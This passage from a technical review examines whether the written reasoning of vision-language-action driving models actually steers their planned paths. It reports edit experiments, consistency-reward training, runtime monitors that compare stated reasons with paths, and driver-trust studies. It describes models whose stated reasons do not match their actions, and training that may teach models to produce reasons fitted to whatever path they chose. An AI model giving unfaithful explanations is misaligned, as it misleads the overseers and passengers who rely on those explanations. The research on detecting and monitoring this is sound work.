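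When the models ran again on the edited images, their reasoning consistently stopped mentioning the removed object, so the text depended on what the cameras showed. But the path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues looked for such mismatches by hand and do not report how often they occur.

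In scenes where the unedited reasoning committed to going left or right, the team also checked whether the accompanying path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on the NVIDIA data. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about what chance would give.

AutoVLA's reasoning agreed with its path about nine times in ten, but changing the reasoning hardly changed the path. The model probably derives both from the same images and driving instructions.

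Road shape may partly explain the Alpamayo models' low agreement. If a car nudges right around an obstacle while the road bends left, its path can end to the left of where it started even though the text was accurate. Road shape would not explain the truck scene, where the path stayed on the same side when the text changed sides.

### Contradictory reasons for the same scene

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) inserted five much more extreme reasons into a single scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. One reason warned of a pedestrian approaching the crossing, and another said that the light had turned red and the car must brake at once. The other three were instructions to accelerate hard, to turn left and to turn right. If the text steered the car, the five reasons would produce clearly different paths.

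They tried this on two driving models, Alpamayo-1.5 and OpenREAD, and two general-purpose vision-language models. With the images available, each model's five paths were nearly identical. They then hid the images, the record of the car's recent motion, or both. OpenREAD's paths began to separate when it had only the motion record, and separated clearly when it had neither. The text could therefore steer OpenREAD, but it had no visible effect when the images contradicted it. Alpamayo-1.5's paths stayed together in every condition. The general-purpose models produced near-zero or meaningless paths without the images.

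The Alpamayo-1.5 result conflicts with the one from KAIST, where changing the meaning of the reasoning moved that model's path by about half a metre on average. Chembu and colleagues judged plotted paths by eye, and half a metre is easy to miss on a path tens of metres long, though a turn or an emergency stop would have been obvious. The two teams may also have inserted the text differently. Manalu and colleagues checked their procedure by reinserting each model's unedited reasoning, and they averaged over 349 events, so their result is the better evidence that the wording has some effect. Neither experiment found the large changes of path that would have matched the edited reasoning.

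The benchmark covers 850 scenes from nuScenes and tests whether models can identify which objects matter. It sorts visible objects into three groups: active, dormant and distractor. Removing an active object, such as a green light overhead, would change what the car does. A pedestrian beside the crossing is dormant, because one step into the road would make them matter. A parked car that doesn't affect the manoeuvre is a distractor. A language model drafted the classification for each scene and people reviewed it, correcting 46% of 3,189 drafts. From the reviewed classifications, Chembu and colleagues produced 7,285 questions and 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes, such as the same junction with the light turned red.

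The test covered ten driving models and three general-purpose ones. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. When a question described an altered scene, models often left the planned path unchanged (98.7% of cases for ORION, 89.0% for RecogDrive and 80.4% for SimLingo). Others changed it far too much. WiseAD did best, changing its path suitably in 48.7% of cases. The images still showed the original scene, so a model had to plan for a red light, for example, while its cameras showed a green one. A model that kept to its original path failed to follow the question, but it was not obviously driving badly.

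Across the 13 models, the share of correct answers was almost uncorrelated with the error of the planned path in the original scene (r = −0.1). With so few models, a moderate relationship could go undetected. Still, developers need to test the planned path even when a model answers questions about traffic well.

### Planning without reasons

If reasoning doesn't steer the path, a model trained without it should drive about as well. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More Than Meets the Eye?* by training models on different kinds of input. Their dataset contains about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving. GPT-4.1 could see the driver's future path when it wrote the reasoning for each sample, so the reasons have the hindsight problem that affects many reference explanations.

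The main model was Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters. The team tested each version on 200 scenarios from each of 14 types and scored its three-second plans out of 100. The open-loop score compares the plan with the recorded drive. In the closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the plan.

| What the model used | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion data, route and written reasons | 92.56 | 92.38 |
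| Images, motion data and route, no reasons | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Motion data and route, no images or reasons | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and written reasons, no motion data or route | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Leaving out the reasons, or both the reasons and the images, made no real difference to the scores. Removing the car's speed, past motion and route lowered them sharply. Song and colleagues propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that these driving models plan mainly from such text inputs and produce their reasoning as a by-product of training.

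A planner can score 92 without images if most cars keep moving much as before over three seconds. In that case, neither the training data nor the test gives a model much need to use its reasoning. The result is good evidence about models trained on such data, but a model trained on harder scenes might learn to use its reasoning.

Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models can't show whether any one of them uses its own reasoning. But Song and colleagues also tested this within one trained model, replacing the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scenario. The open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39, and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17. If the path had followed the wrong decisions, the scores should have dropped much further. However, an average score can hide small changes in the path, which the distance measure from KAIST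 would detect.

In another experiment, the team mirrored the record of the car's past motion, so that a drift to the left appeared as a drift to the right. The reasoning still supported the correct turn based on the images, but in every sample they inspected, the path turned the other way. They also added to the motion data a false sideways speed equal to a tenth of the car's real speed. Over 300 scenarios, this moved the end of the path by 5.89 metres on average, about twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car. GPT-4o, which had no special training for this task, shifted its path by 2.55 metres. A planner needs the car's speed, so some reaction is reasonable. The mirrored record is stronger evidence because the path followed the motion data when it conflicted with the reasoning.

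The team's analysis of attention weights is less convincing. In the network's final layer, 27% of planning's attention went to the motion and route data, 19% to the reasoning and under 2% to the images. In the earlier layers they examined, the reasoning got more attention than the motion and route data. Neither result establishes what influenced the plan, because a network can attend to an input without being influenced by it, as Kim and Canny found with their steering network.

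### What a failed edit can mean

Reasoning may help during training even if its wording has no effect afterwards. A network that learns to write about cyclists may form better internal representations of cyclists, which the planner then uses. NVIDIA found that Alpamayo-R1 planned more accurately with reasoning than without it, which fits this account, but Song and colleagues found no such gain. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning functional if it improves performance, whether or not it is faithful. Better performance is a good reason to keep writing explanations into the training data, but it does not show an assessor that a particular sentence caused a particular manoeuvre.

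Another objection is that the edited text may be unlike the model's training data, in which the words and images agree. A sentence that denies a visible pedestrian doesn't fit that pattern, and empty text or a row of full stops may be even further from it. AutoVLA's large response to deletion and filler could therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the reasoning. The paraphrase control doesn't rule this out, because a paraphrase still fits the scene. A fairer experiment would edit the text to switch between decisions that the scene allows, such as passing a parked van now or waiting behind it.

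It may also be safer if false text has little effect on the car's path. If the reasoning wrongly describes the road as clear but the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should stop. A weak response to edited reasoning therefore doesn't prove that the car drives badly, but it does mean that the reasoning did not control the car.

Manalu and colleagues cite language-model researchers who warn against treating one failed test as conclusive. A sentence may report a cause of the path even if the sentence itself doesn't affect the path. Removing the object from the images is a better test of that possibility, provided that researchers measure changes in both the path and the text.

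Even if an edit changes the path, it does not show that the stated reason affected the path, because the mistake, the negation and the swap all change the stated decision. If the path changes when "stop for the pedestrian" becomes "keep going", it depends on the word "stop" but may not depend on the pedestrian. To test the reason separately from the decision, engineers have to change the pedestrian in the scene.

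### Training models to act on their reasons

Foutter and colleagues set out a strict standard for what training should achieve. They describe an ideal in which a model goes from the scene to a description, then to a justification, a decision and finally a path, and each step depends only on the one before. Overwriting any step should then affect the path only through the steps that follow it:

P(path | do(step k = new text), scene, earlier steps) = average of P(path | final decision)

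with the average taken over the decisions that the new text leads to. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the path must turn right, and the images must not be able to restore the original plan by another route.

The definition applies to any robot that writes text before it acts, although the team's own experiments all use driving data. To meet the definition, a robot arm would have to move its gripper to the rim of a mug if engineers changed "grasp the mug by the handle" to "grasp the mug by the rim". Taken literally, the definition is too strict for a working machine. The words "turn right" don't give the position of the kerb, so a planner needs some direct access to the images to avoid hitting it.

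Foutter and colleagues consider the interventions in this definition generally impractical to optimise directly, so they reward consistency instead. Their critic, a small vision-language model called Pinocchio, judges five pairs:

- scene and description
- description and justification
- justification and decision
- decision and path
- justification and path

Pinocchio was trained on labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 100 sample traces, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. Pinocchio was 87% accurate on labelled examples that were not in its training data.

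During reinforcement learning, the model receives

reward = −(average displacement error) + Σ log c, summed over the five pairs

where c is Pinocchio's estimate of the probability that a pair is consistent, and there is a further term for using the right format. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is about −0.5. If one of them falls to 0.1, it drops to about −2.7, so a single contradiction costs the model a lot.

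The team trained on about 100,000 driving scenarios from the United States and tested on about 20,000 from Germany. They used Gemini to judge what share of the outputs was consistent throughout.

| Training reward | Consistent throughout | Average displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| None, learned from examples only | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Accurate path | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Agreement with expert reasoning, scored by another model | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
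| Accurate path and Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

Pinocchio's reward produced the most consistent outputs but slightly reduced accuracy. Gemini produced both the critic's training labels and the final scores, so some of the gain in consistency may come from learning to produce outputs that Gemini scores highly. The team also concedes that a model can pass every consistency check without using its stated reasoning to compute its path, as AutoVLA seems to do.

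During training, one comparison model received rewards based on what happened when its reasoning was swapped for stored alternatives. Its outputs were consistent 43.9% of the time, hardly more often than those of a model rewarded for accuracy alone. Foutter and colleagues did not report editing the trained models' reasoning to test whether their paths had come to depend on it more.

The team used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to images of 66 scenes and then to judge the responses. The Pinocchio-trained model planned an appropriate path in 31.8% of the scenes and gave appropriate reasoning in 18.2%. Its reasoning both recognised the hazard and correctly explained the path in only 7.6%, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The team describes this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about five scenes against three. In about 16 of the 21 scenes where the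 path was appropriate, the reasoning did not correctly explain it.

NVIDIA's training of its Alpamayo models also rewards consistency between reasoning and action, and the KAIST edits come close to an intervention test for these models. The effect of a swap rose from 0.07 metres in Alpamayo-R1, without reinforcement learning, to 0.48 metres in Alpamayo-1.5, with it. The effect of a negation rose from 0.10 to 0.60 metres. The wording apparently gained influence, but agreement between the stated direction and the path did not improve. The consistency reward may not be the cause, because the reinforcement learning also rewarded path quality and good reasoning. In a separate comparison of Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 samples, Foutter and colleagues found that paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

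Chembu and colleagues suspect that this consistency reward discourages any reasoning that doesn't fit common ways of driving, including correct reasoning about unusual situations. On their causal questions, Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points lower than Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model built on the same kind of language network. OpenREAD, whose training graded its answers separately from its path, scored only 2.3 points lower than its own base model. The team drew this hypothesis from three models with different training and did not retrain any of them to test it.

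Another remedy is to train the network on better labels, such as those in the simulated part of DriveLM, which come from a driving program's own record. But the network can learn to imitate these labels without using them to plan, so engineers would still have to edit its sentences and see whether its path changes.

### Letting stated facts veto a path

Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, avoid the problem by taking the reasoning out of the planner. They kept an existing planner, Drive-JEPA, unchanged and trained a separate vision-language model to write a fact sheet about each scene. The sheet lists the traffic light and the distance to its stop line, the vehicle ahead, nearby road users, and how far the car can go before it must stop. A fixed rule then removes any of the planner's 32 proposed paths that conflicts with the sheet, for instance by crossing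 the stop line at a red light. The system uses the planner's highest-ranked remaining path, or its original choice if none remains. If the filter changes the chosen path, engineers can look up which stated fact caused the change.

They tested this on 225 groups of difficult scenes, using a score out of 100 that combines safety checks with progress and comfort. The fact check raised the score from 41.2 to 43.6. Using facts from the wrong scene scored 3.5 points lower. Because rejecting a path might help whatever the reason, the team added a control that switched to the next-best path in the same frames without consulting any facts. The fact check beat this control by 2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 4.2, so the content of the facts may not have helped. When they replaced the model's facts with exact ones from maps and annotations, the margin over the control was 3.6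 points, and the interval, from 1.7 to 5.6, excluded zero.

Jain and colleagues also gave the fact sheet to two learned components as an ordinary input. One of them re-ranked the proposed paths, and removing the facts changed its choice in more than a third of the frames. The facts therefore influenced its choice, but the path it chose complied with them in only about half of the frames, and it scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without them. Both components performed worse than the unchanged planner, so a better design might still use the facts well.

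The fact check changed the path in 1,221 frames, and the simulator confirmed the stated fact in 40% of them. The model also missed about a third of the red lights in recorded images, and a missed light triggers no check. Further training made the facts more accurate, but the gain from the check fell from 2.4 to 1.2 points. Jain and colleagues argue that the method suits a safety case because a reviewer can trace every intervention to a statement and compare that statement with the map. The developers would still need separate evidence that the statements are correct. The fact sheet explains only why the system rejected a path, not why the planner originally chose it.

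## Using explanations to detect failures while the system runs

A stated reason may help detect a failure even if it doesn't affect how the car drives. Suppose a model outputs "keep distance to the van ahead" and then, as fog thickens, "keep lane since the road is clear". The van is still there, so the new reason suggests that the model has lost track of it. A runtime monitor, a separate check that runs during operation, could raise an alarm at such a change. It could also raise one when the reason contradicts the planned path, for example if the text describes a stop but the path continues through the junction.

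### Alarms when the reason changes

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, measured how often a changed reason goes with a changed path. They ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded driving scenes, first with clean camera images and then with eight kinds of disturbed images: four strengths of random noise, darkness, excessive brightness, and light and heavy fog. Both runs in each of the 15,968 resulting pairs used the same random seed, so only the images differed. They counted an alarm if even one word of the reason changed.

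The planned path moved by an average of 4.1 metres in the 10,525 pairs where the reason stayed the same, and 21.8 metres in the 5,443 pairs where the reason changed.

These are not distances on the road. The paper's formula combines the shifts at all 64 points of the path into one number:

deviation = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

where dᵢ is the distance between the two paths at point i. If every point moves by 0.625 metres, the deviation is √(64 × 0.625²) = 5 metres. By this formula, 21.8 metres corresponds to a typical shift of about 2.7 metres per point, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre. Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat any deviation above 5 metres as unsafe and say it is enough to carry a car across several lanes at highway speed. A typical shift of 0.6 metres would not do that, although the end of the path can move much further than the rest.

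Exact matching, which counts any changed word as an alarm, may seem crude, so the researchers also tried two graded measures. One was the share of words the two reasons had in common. The other used a language model to turn each reason into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. The absolute correlation with trajectory deviation was 0.45 for shared words, 0.54 for meaning and 0.53 for exact matching.

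The meaning-based measure did as well as exact matching overall but could miss dangerous changes in short sentences. It gave "keep distance to the lead vehicle" and "keep lane since the road is clear" a similarity above 0.85 out of 1, although a car following the second instruction might not slow down for the vehicle ahead. Exact matching caught such changes and raised few alarms over harmless rewording, because 98.9% of the changed reasons had a different action word or object. But Alpamayo-R1 writes short sentences from a limited vocabulary, and a model with a freer style would probably set off more false alarms.

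### A correlation of 0.99 and one of 0.53

The results for each disturbance show how the text and the path changed together. In the last two columns, a changed reason counts as an alarm, and a deviation above 5 metres counts as the event to detect.

| Disturbance | Reason changed | Deviation above 5 m | Large deviations detected | False alarms among the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 16.9% | 18.1% | 76.5% | 3.7% |
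| Noise, weakest | 18.1% | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% |
| Brightness | 31.9% | 34.7% | 72.8% | 10.2% |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 47.3% | 60.0% | 10.2% |
| Noise, second level | 35.0% | 48.5% | 60.1% | 11.3% |
| Darkness | 39.0% | 51.7% | 63.5% | 12.8% |
| Noise, third level | 45.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% | 18.9% |
| Noise, strongest | 52.7% | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% |
| All pairs | 34.1% | 43.8% | 64.7% | 10.2% |

The correlation between changed reasons and trajectory deviation was 0.99 across the eight disturbances but only 0.53 across individual pairs. At that level, a changed reason accounts for about 28% of the variation in deviation (0.53² ≈ 0.28).

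The correlation is 0.99 for the averages but 0.53 for single scenes because averaging removes the differences between scenes. Stronger disturbances change more reasons and move more paths, so the eight averages fall almost on a straight line, even though the reason and the path often change in different scenes. Under the strongest noise, about 26% of all scenes had a large path deviation with no change in the reason, and another 8% had a changed reason without a large deviation. The 0.99 correlation helps to rank disturbances by severity, but 0.53 is the better guide to how well an alarm would work, because a monitor has to work on one scene at a time.

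The alarm also became less reliable as conditions worsened. Under the strongest noise, it missed more than a third of the large deviations and went off for over a quarter of the remaining pairs. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that when the images become too poor, the language part of the model falls back on common phrases, which may stay the same while the path fails. The sentences also sounded as confident with ruined images as with clean ones.

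Darkness changed 39% of the reasons but added only 0.05 metres to the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned and recorded paths. Priyadershi and Frtunikj take this as a sign that the text can reflect a change in conditions before the path gets worse. But in 51.7% of scenes, darkness also moved the path more than 5 metres, on their measure, from the plan made with clean images. The average error barely rose, so some plans must have moved closer to the recorded path. In this study, an "unsafe" event is a large change of plan, which may be harmless.

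### How many alarms would be false

Across all pairs, 83% of the alarms coincided with a large deviation. This share would not hold in ordinary driving, because large deviations occurred in 44% of the test pairs and dangerous plans should be far rarer on the road.

Suppose that one plan in 100 is dangerous and that the monitor performs as it did over all pairs. In 10,000 plans:

- 100 are dangerous, and the monitor detects 65 of them.
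- 9,900 are not, and 10.2% of those, or about 1,010, cause false alarms.

Only 65 of the 1,075 alarms, or 6%, would be correct. A car that plans ten times a second makes 10,000 plans in less than 17 minutes, so it would raise a false alarm about once a second. With the better rates for light fog, 17% of the alarms would be correct. With the overall rates, if only one plan in 1,000 were dangerous, less than 1% of the alarms would be correct.

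A monitor can also miss many failures. In the later causal-graph study by Priyadershi and colleagues, the reason changed in only 48.4% of the cases with the largest deviations, so an alarm based on changes in the text would have missed the other 51.6%. The drop from 64.7% in the earlier study shows how much a detection rate depends on the test. It doesn't show that the model got worse, because the two studies used different disturbances and thresholds.

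### Working without a clean copy

Both studies compared a disturbed scene with a clean copy of the same scene, but a car driving in fog has only the foggy images. Priyadershi and Frtunikj say that their experiment is not a deployable monitor, and they propose two untested substitutes. One compares the reasons the model gives from one moment to the next. The other trains a small classifier on the paired data to predict from the text alone whether the path has moved.

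A monitor that compares successive reasons would need some other way to tell whether the scene had changed, because a reason ought to change when a pedestrian steps into the road. It would also miss a fault that was present from the start, or fog that thickened before the comparison began.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) compares several warning signals for robots, based on planned movements instead of written reasons. It scores them by AUROC, the probability that a failing attempt gets a higher alarm score than a successful one (0.5 is chance). Comparing each new batch of movements with the previous one was impossible at the first step, and this method's AUROC reached 0.70 only by about the twelfth. Rewording the instruction and measuring how far the planned movements disagreed gave a signal at the first step, but with an AUROC of only about 0.60. The experiment covered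 one model and one change of conditions.

*ReAP* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between two other robot monitors. One warned earlier on average but detected few of the failures, while the other was more accurate overall but warned later.

### Checking the path against the stated manoeuvre

A monitor does not need a clean copy if it compares the reason with the path that comes with it. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested this in *Drive the Thoughts* on 150 reasons and paths from Alpamayo-1.5, recorded in simulated scenes that NVIDIA had reconstructed from real drives. They selected the scenes for variety, so their rates may not match those in ordinary traffic.

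They first checked whether each reason was good enough to judge the path against. Annotators accepted a reason only if its claims about the scene were true, the manoeuvre it proposed was safe, and the claims supported the manoeuvre. Only 100 of the 150 reasons passed. Most of the others described something the images did not support, such as a lead vehicle that was really in the next lane. Annotators accepted 61 of the 75 reasons for keeping the lane but only 16 of the 42 for changing lane.

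The monitor then has to extract a checkable claim from the text. "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane" becomes the claim that the car will move a little to the left without leaving its lane. Next, the monitor has to describe the path in the same terms. The path is only a list of positions and speeds, so Yu and colleagues tried three ways of making the comparison:

- A rule-based monitor looks up the reason in a dictionary of about 200 phrases, converts the path into labels such as "steer left" using fixed thresholds, and checks that the labels match.
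- An ego-frame monitor gives the text and the path's coordinates to a language model, which scores their agreement from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.
- A lane-aware monitor works the same way but adds the path's distance from the centre of the lane, taken from a detailed map.

In the trash-bin scene, the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane centre to 0.54 metres left of it, matching the text "nudge left". Because the road curved right, the path still ended 6.58 metres to the right of the direction the car had been pointing. The ego-frame monitor therefore raised a false alarm, but the lane-aware monitor did not.

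Annotators judged that 26 of the 100 paths failed to carry out the stated manoeuvre, and separately that nine were unsafe. The table gives results for two of the four scoring models, Claude Opus 5.5 (a large language model from Anthropic) and Jev 1.14 (which returns only probabilities). It also includes a simple monitor that ignores the text and raises an alarm when another road user is within two seconds' travel.

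| Monitor | Contradictions detected (of 26) | Alarms on consistent paths (of 74) | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Alarms on safe paths (of 91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 |
| Ego-frame, Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 |
| Lane-aware, Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 7 | 38 |
| Two-second distance | – | – | 4 | 33 |

The lane information helped with all four scoring models, mostly by removing false alarms on curves. Paths that contradicted their reason were also unsafe more often than those that matched it (27% compared with 3%), though these percentages are rough because only nine paths were unsafe. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, the lane-aware monitor flagged seven to ten, depending on the scoring model, and the ego-frame monitor did about as well.

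Most paths that contradicted their stated reasons were still safe. The lane-aware monitor with Opus 5.5 raised 18 alarms on safe paths, of which four matched their text and 14 contradicted it. Even with a perfect detector of contradictions, only 27% of alarms would have been on dangerous paths.

Speed is another obstacle. The model makes a new plan every 100 milliseconds. The large language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically took 3.75 seconds to check a plan, so it could check about one in 38. Jev 1.14 took 102 milliseconds but gave many more false alarms than Opus 5.5.

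Because the car replans often, a monitor could wait for two contradictions in a row before raising an alarm. With a smaller scoring model, this raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but reduced the share of contradictions detected from 88% to 60%. Yu and colleagues suggest using a strict threshold for drastic reactions such as an emergency manoeuvre, and a loose one for marking plans that engineers will review later.

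These results depend on people screening the reasons first, which would not happen in a running car. Another eight unsafe paths came with the 50 reasons that failed the screening. In those cases, a path might match a false reason perfectly, and the monitor would not flag it.

The problem in the curve example also affects earlier measurements. Manalu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its stated side about as often as chance, but they judged the side without lane geometry. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) used keywords and rules about the car's motion, and reported an average consistency of 48.3% for Alpamayo-R1. Yu and colleagues' annotators, who took the road into account, found agreement in 74% of the cases they kept. The studies used different scenes and two versions of the model, so the way they measured consistency may not explain the whole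 difference. Still, a safety case that quotes a consistency rate should state how the evaluators described the path.

### Choosing robot actions that match the plan

A robot can make the same comparison before it moves. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated robot arm whose VLA writes a plan for each stage of a task, such as "pick up the soup", then generates the movements. On familiar tasks the plans were usually right, but the arm might still pick up the wrong item, such as the cream cheese.

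Their method generates up to ten sequences of movements for the same stage of the plan. A simulator predicts where each sequence would leave the objects. GPT-4o then compares an image of the predicted result with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence whose predicted result matches. The figures below are success rates for a model trained on their largest dataset, with 50 attempts at each task.

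| Test | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| New camera angle and background | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of learned tasks | 38% | 53% |

The check can only select from the options the model generates. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on their smallest dataset, its success rate on new combinations was 18% without the check and 16% with it.

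The method's forecasts were also nearly perfect in the experiments, because it rehearsed each sequence in a copy of the robot's simulator. If the arm dropped a mug in rehearsal, the robot could try something else. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy, and would act on any mistakes in it. GPT-4o sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object or what lay behind another object. The average time per step rose from 147 milliseconds with one candidate to 347 with ten. A single GPT-4o query took 7 to 10 seconds, although the system ran these queries in the background.

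Wu and colleagues call the match between a plan and its outcome "faithfulness", but their check uses the plan as a specification. It makes the robot do what the written plan states, whether or not the plan would otherwise have influenced its movements. If the plan is wrong, the check will still favour movements that carry it out.

### Why a reason can warn without steering

These results are compatible with the experiments in which editing a model's reasoning barely changed its path, because the text and the path can have a common cause. If fog makes the network lose track of the van, both may change, and the changed text is a useful warning even if editing it by hand would not change the path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this possibility and describe their result as correlational.

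The text may also have some influence on the driving. In *Lost in Fog*, Alpamayo-R1's average error was 2.33 metres when it could not write out its reasons and 2.06 metres when it could. This shows that writing helped under those settings, but not that the content of a particular sentence mattered. *VLADriveBench* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulation, it found a causal effect of the reasoning on Alpamayo-1.5's actions but none on ORION's, which broadly fits the results from edited text. A monitor can work whether or not the text influences the driving, as long as the text is correlated with failures in the conditions where the car drives.

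The common cause determines which failures each monitor can detect. If the network stops detecting the van, the text and the path may both change but still agree. A monitor that checks for changes could raise an alarm, but one that checks for contradictions would not. If the network detects the van but its path decoder fails, the text may stay accurate while the path goes wrong. Only the monitor that checks for contradictions could then detect the failure. Two of the nine unsafe paths in Yu and colleagues' main test matched their reasons, so even a perfect check for contradictions would have passed them.

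### What a safety case could claim

In a safety case, developers could present such a monitor as one source of warnings. Priyadershi and colleagues drew criteria for runtime monitoring from the standards. These criteria require a timely signal of an anomaly, and a correlation can serve as that signal. A suitable claim might be that, for this version of the model and within stated weather and road conditions, the monitor detects a given share of dangerous plans early enough for the car to respond and raises no more than a given number of false alarms per hour.

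To support that claim, developers would need detection rates for dangerous plans, not just changed ones, and false-alarm rates from ordinary driving. They would also need to show that the response to an alarm is safe, since braking hard once a minute in response to false alarms would itself be hazardous. The alarms did not affect the car in either driving study, so neither study shows that a monitor would prevent accidents.

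The detection rate can then be used to calculate risk. If one plan in 10,000 is dangerous and the monitor detects 65% of those, it misses 35 dangerous plans in every million plans. This estimate holds only if the monitor also detects 65% of the failures that occur in service. The same network produces the model's text and path, so conditions that ruin one can make the other less informative, as the strongest noise did. A developer who measured the detection rate in light fog would overestimate the monitor's protection in worse conditions.

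The absence of an alarm from the monitor would not support a claim that a plan is safe. If the monitor did raise an alarm, engineers would still have to find out why the plan went wrong. For example, if the text changes from "keep distance to the van" to "the road is clear", they have a good reason to suspect that the detector lost the van, but they would have to test that on the images.

Developers would have to repeat the measurements after retraining the model. NVIDIA has already released a successor to Alpamayo-1.5, and its training methods reward agreement between reasons and paths. This reward could make the path follow a sound reason more often, or it could train the model to produce a reason that fits whatever path it has selected. Either change would reduce the number of alarms from the monitor, but only the first would make the car safer.

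## Experiments with drivers and passengers

A person in the car can partly act as a runtime monitor. If a driver hears that the car is slowing for a van but sees an empty road, the driver can tell that something is wrong and take over before the car does anything dangerous. But a convincing explanation might also lead the driver to stop watching the road. To find out which happens, researchers have to measure what people do as well as how they feel.

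### Opinions and behaviour

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Ratings of qualities such as competence and reliability | Opinion |
| Workload | Usually NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on mental demand, effort, frustration and three similar scales | Opinion |
| Situation awareness | Questions about the surrounding traffic, for example while the simulator is paused | Knowledge |
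| Takeover time | Seconds from a request or a failure until the driver is in control | Behaviour |
| Driving performance | Collisions, lane departures, missed signs, speed | Behaviour |

Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in the surroundings, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. A driver who has it should take over from the car better. Researchers measure both how quickly people take over and how they drive afterwards, because someone can grab the wheel within a second and still swerve into the next lane.

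Experimenters can measure reliance as behaviour by watching whether people leave control to the car. Asking people what they would do records only their opinion. In *TRUCE-AV* (2025), participants reported their trust throughout two simulated rides of 11 to 12 minutes each. These repeated reports let researchers link a drop in trust to an event such as fog, but they are still opinions.

### How trust can rise while calibration gets worse

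To judge trust calibration, researchers need to know the car's actual reliability as well as how much people rely on it. Suppose a car handles 90% of junctions without help in clear weather and 40% in fog. Drivers estimate how likely it is to manage the next junction, once without explanations and once after hearing confident ones:

| | Actual reliability | Estimate without explanations | Estimate with explanations |
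|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 90% | 70% | 85% |
| Fog | 40% | 50% | 85% |
| Average | 65% | 60% | 85% |

The calibration error is the average distance between estimate and reliability:

without explanations: (20 + 10) / 2 = 15 percentage points

with explanations: (5 + 45) / 2 = 25 percentage points

Drivers now overestimate the car by 45 percentage points in fog, where they most need to watch it. The result would still look like a success on a questionnaire, because average trust has risen from 60% to 85%.

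Real questionnaires are harder to use this way because nobody can say how reliable a car must be to justify a rating of 5 out of 7. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting how often people mistakenly leave control to a car that is failing and how often they take over from one that is working properly. The first count requires a car that sometimes fails. The automation never failed in the main experiments described below, so those experiments can reveal unnecessary distrust but not dangerous overtrust.

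### Drivers who share control

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 Stanford students aged 18 to 27 drive a simulated car over a 12-kilometre course for about half an hour. The car could brake by itself for debris or a jaywalker. Just before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking" (a "how" message), another heard "Obstacle ahead" (a "why" message), a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

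The simulator recorded collisions, speeding, traffic-light violations, missed stop signs, driving time, and how often the car ran over the edge of the road. The messages made a significant difference only to how often the car ran over the edge. Drivers who heard only the "how" message, "Car is braking", did so 2.81 times on average, and those who also heard the reason did so 1.06 times. Without the "how" message, hearing the reason made no difference.

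Giving the reason removed the harm done by a bare announcement, but drivers who heard only the reason stayed on the road no better than drivers who heard nothing. Even this result could be due to chance. If messages had no effect and the six measures were independent, at least one would still reach the 5% threshold about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26). Koo and colleagues suggest that the bare announcement made drivers feel that the car was in charge, which would explain why a message about braking affected steering, but they did not measure that feeling.

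Drivers accepted the system more when they heard a reason, but Koo and colleagues report that drivers felt worst when they heard both "how" and "why", the combination that led to the safest driving. The published figures make the result on feelings hard to confirm. Higher scores are supposed to mean better feelings, yet the condition described as the least positive scored 15.57 and the one described as the most positive scored 11.75.

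### Spoken and visual explanations

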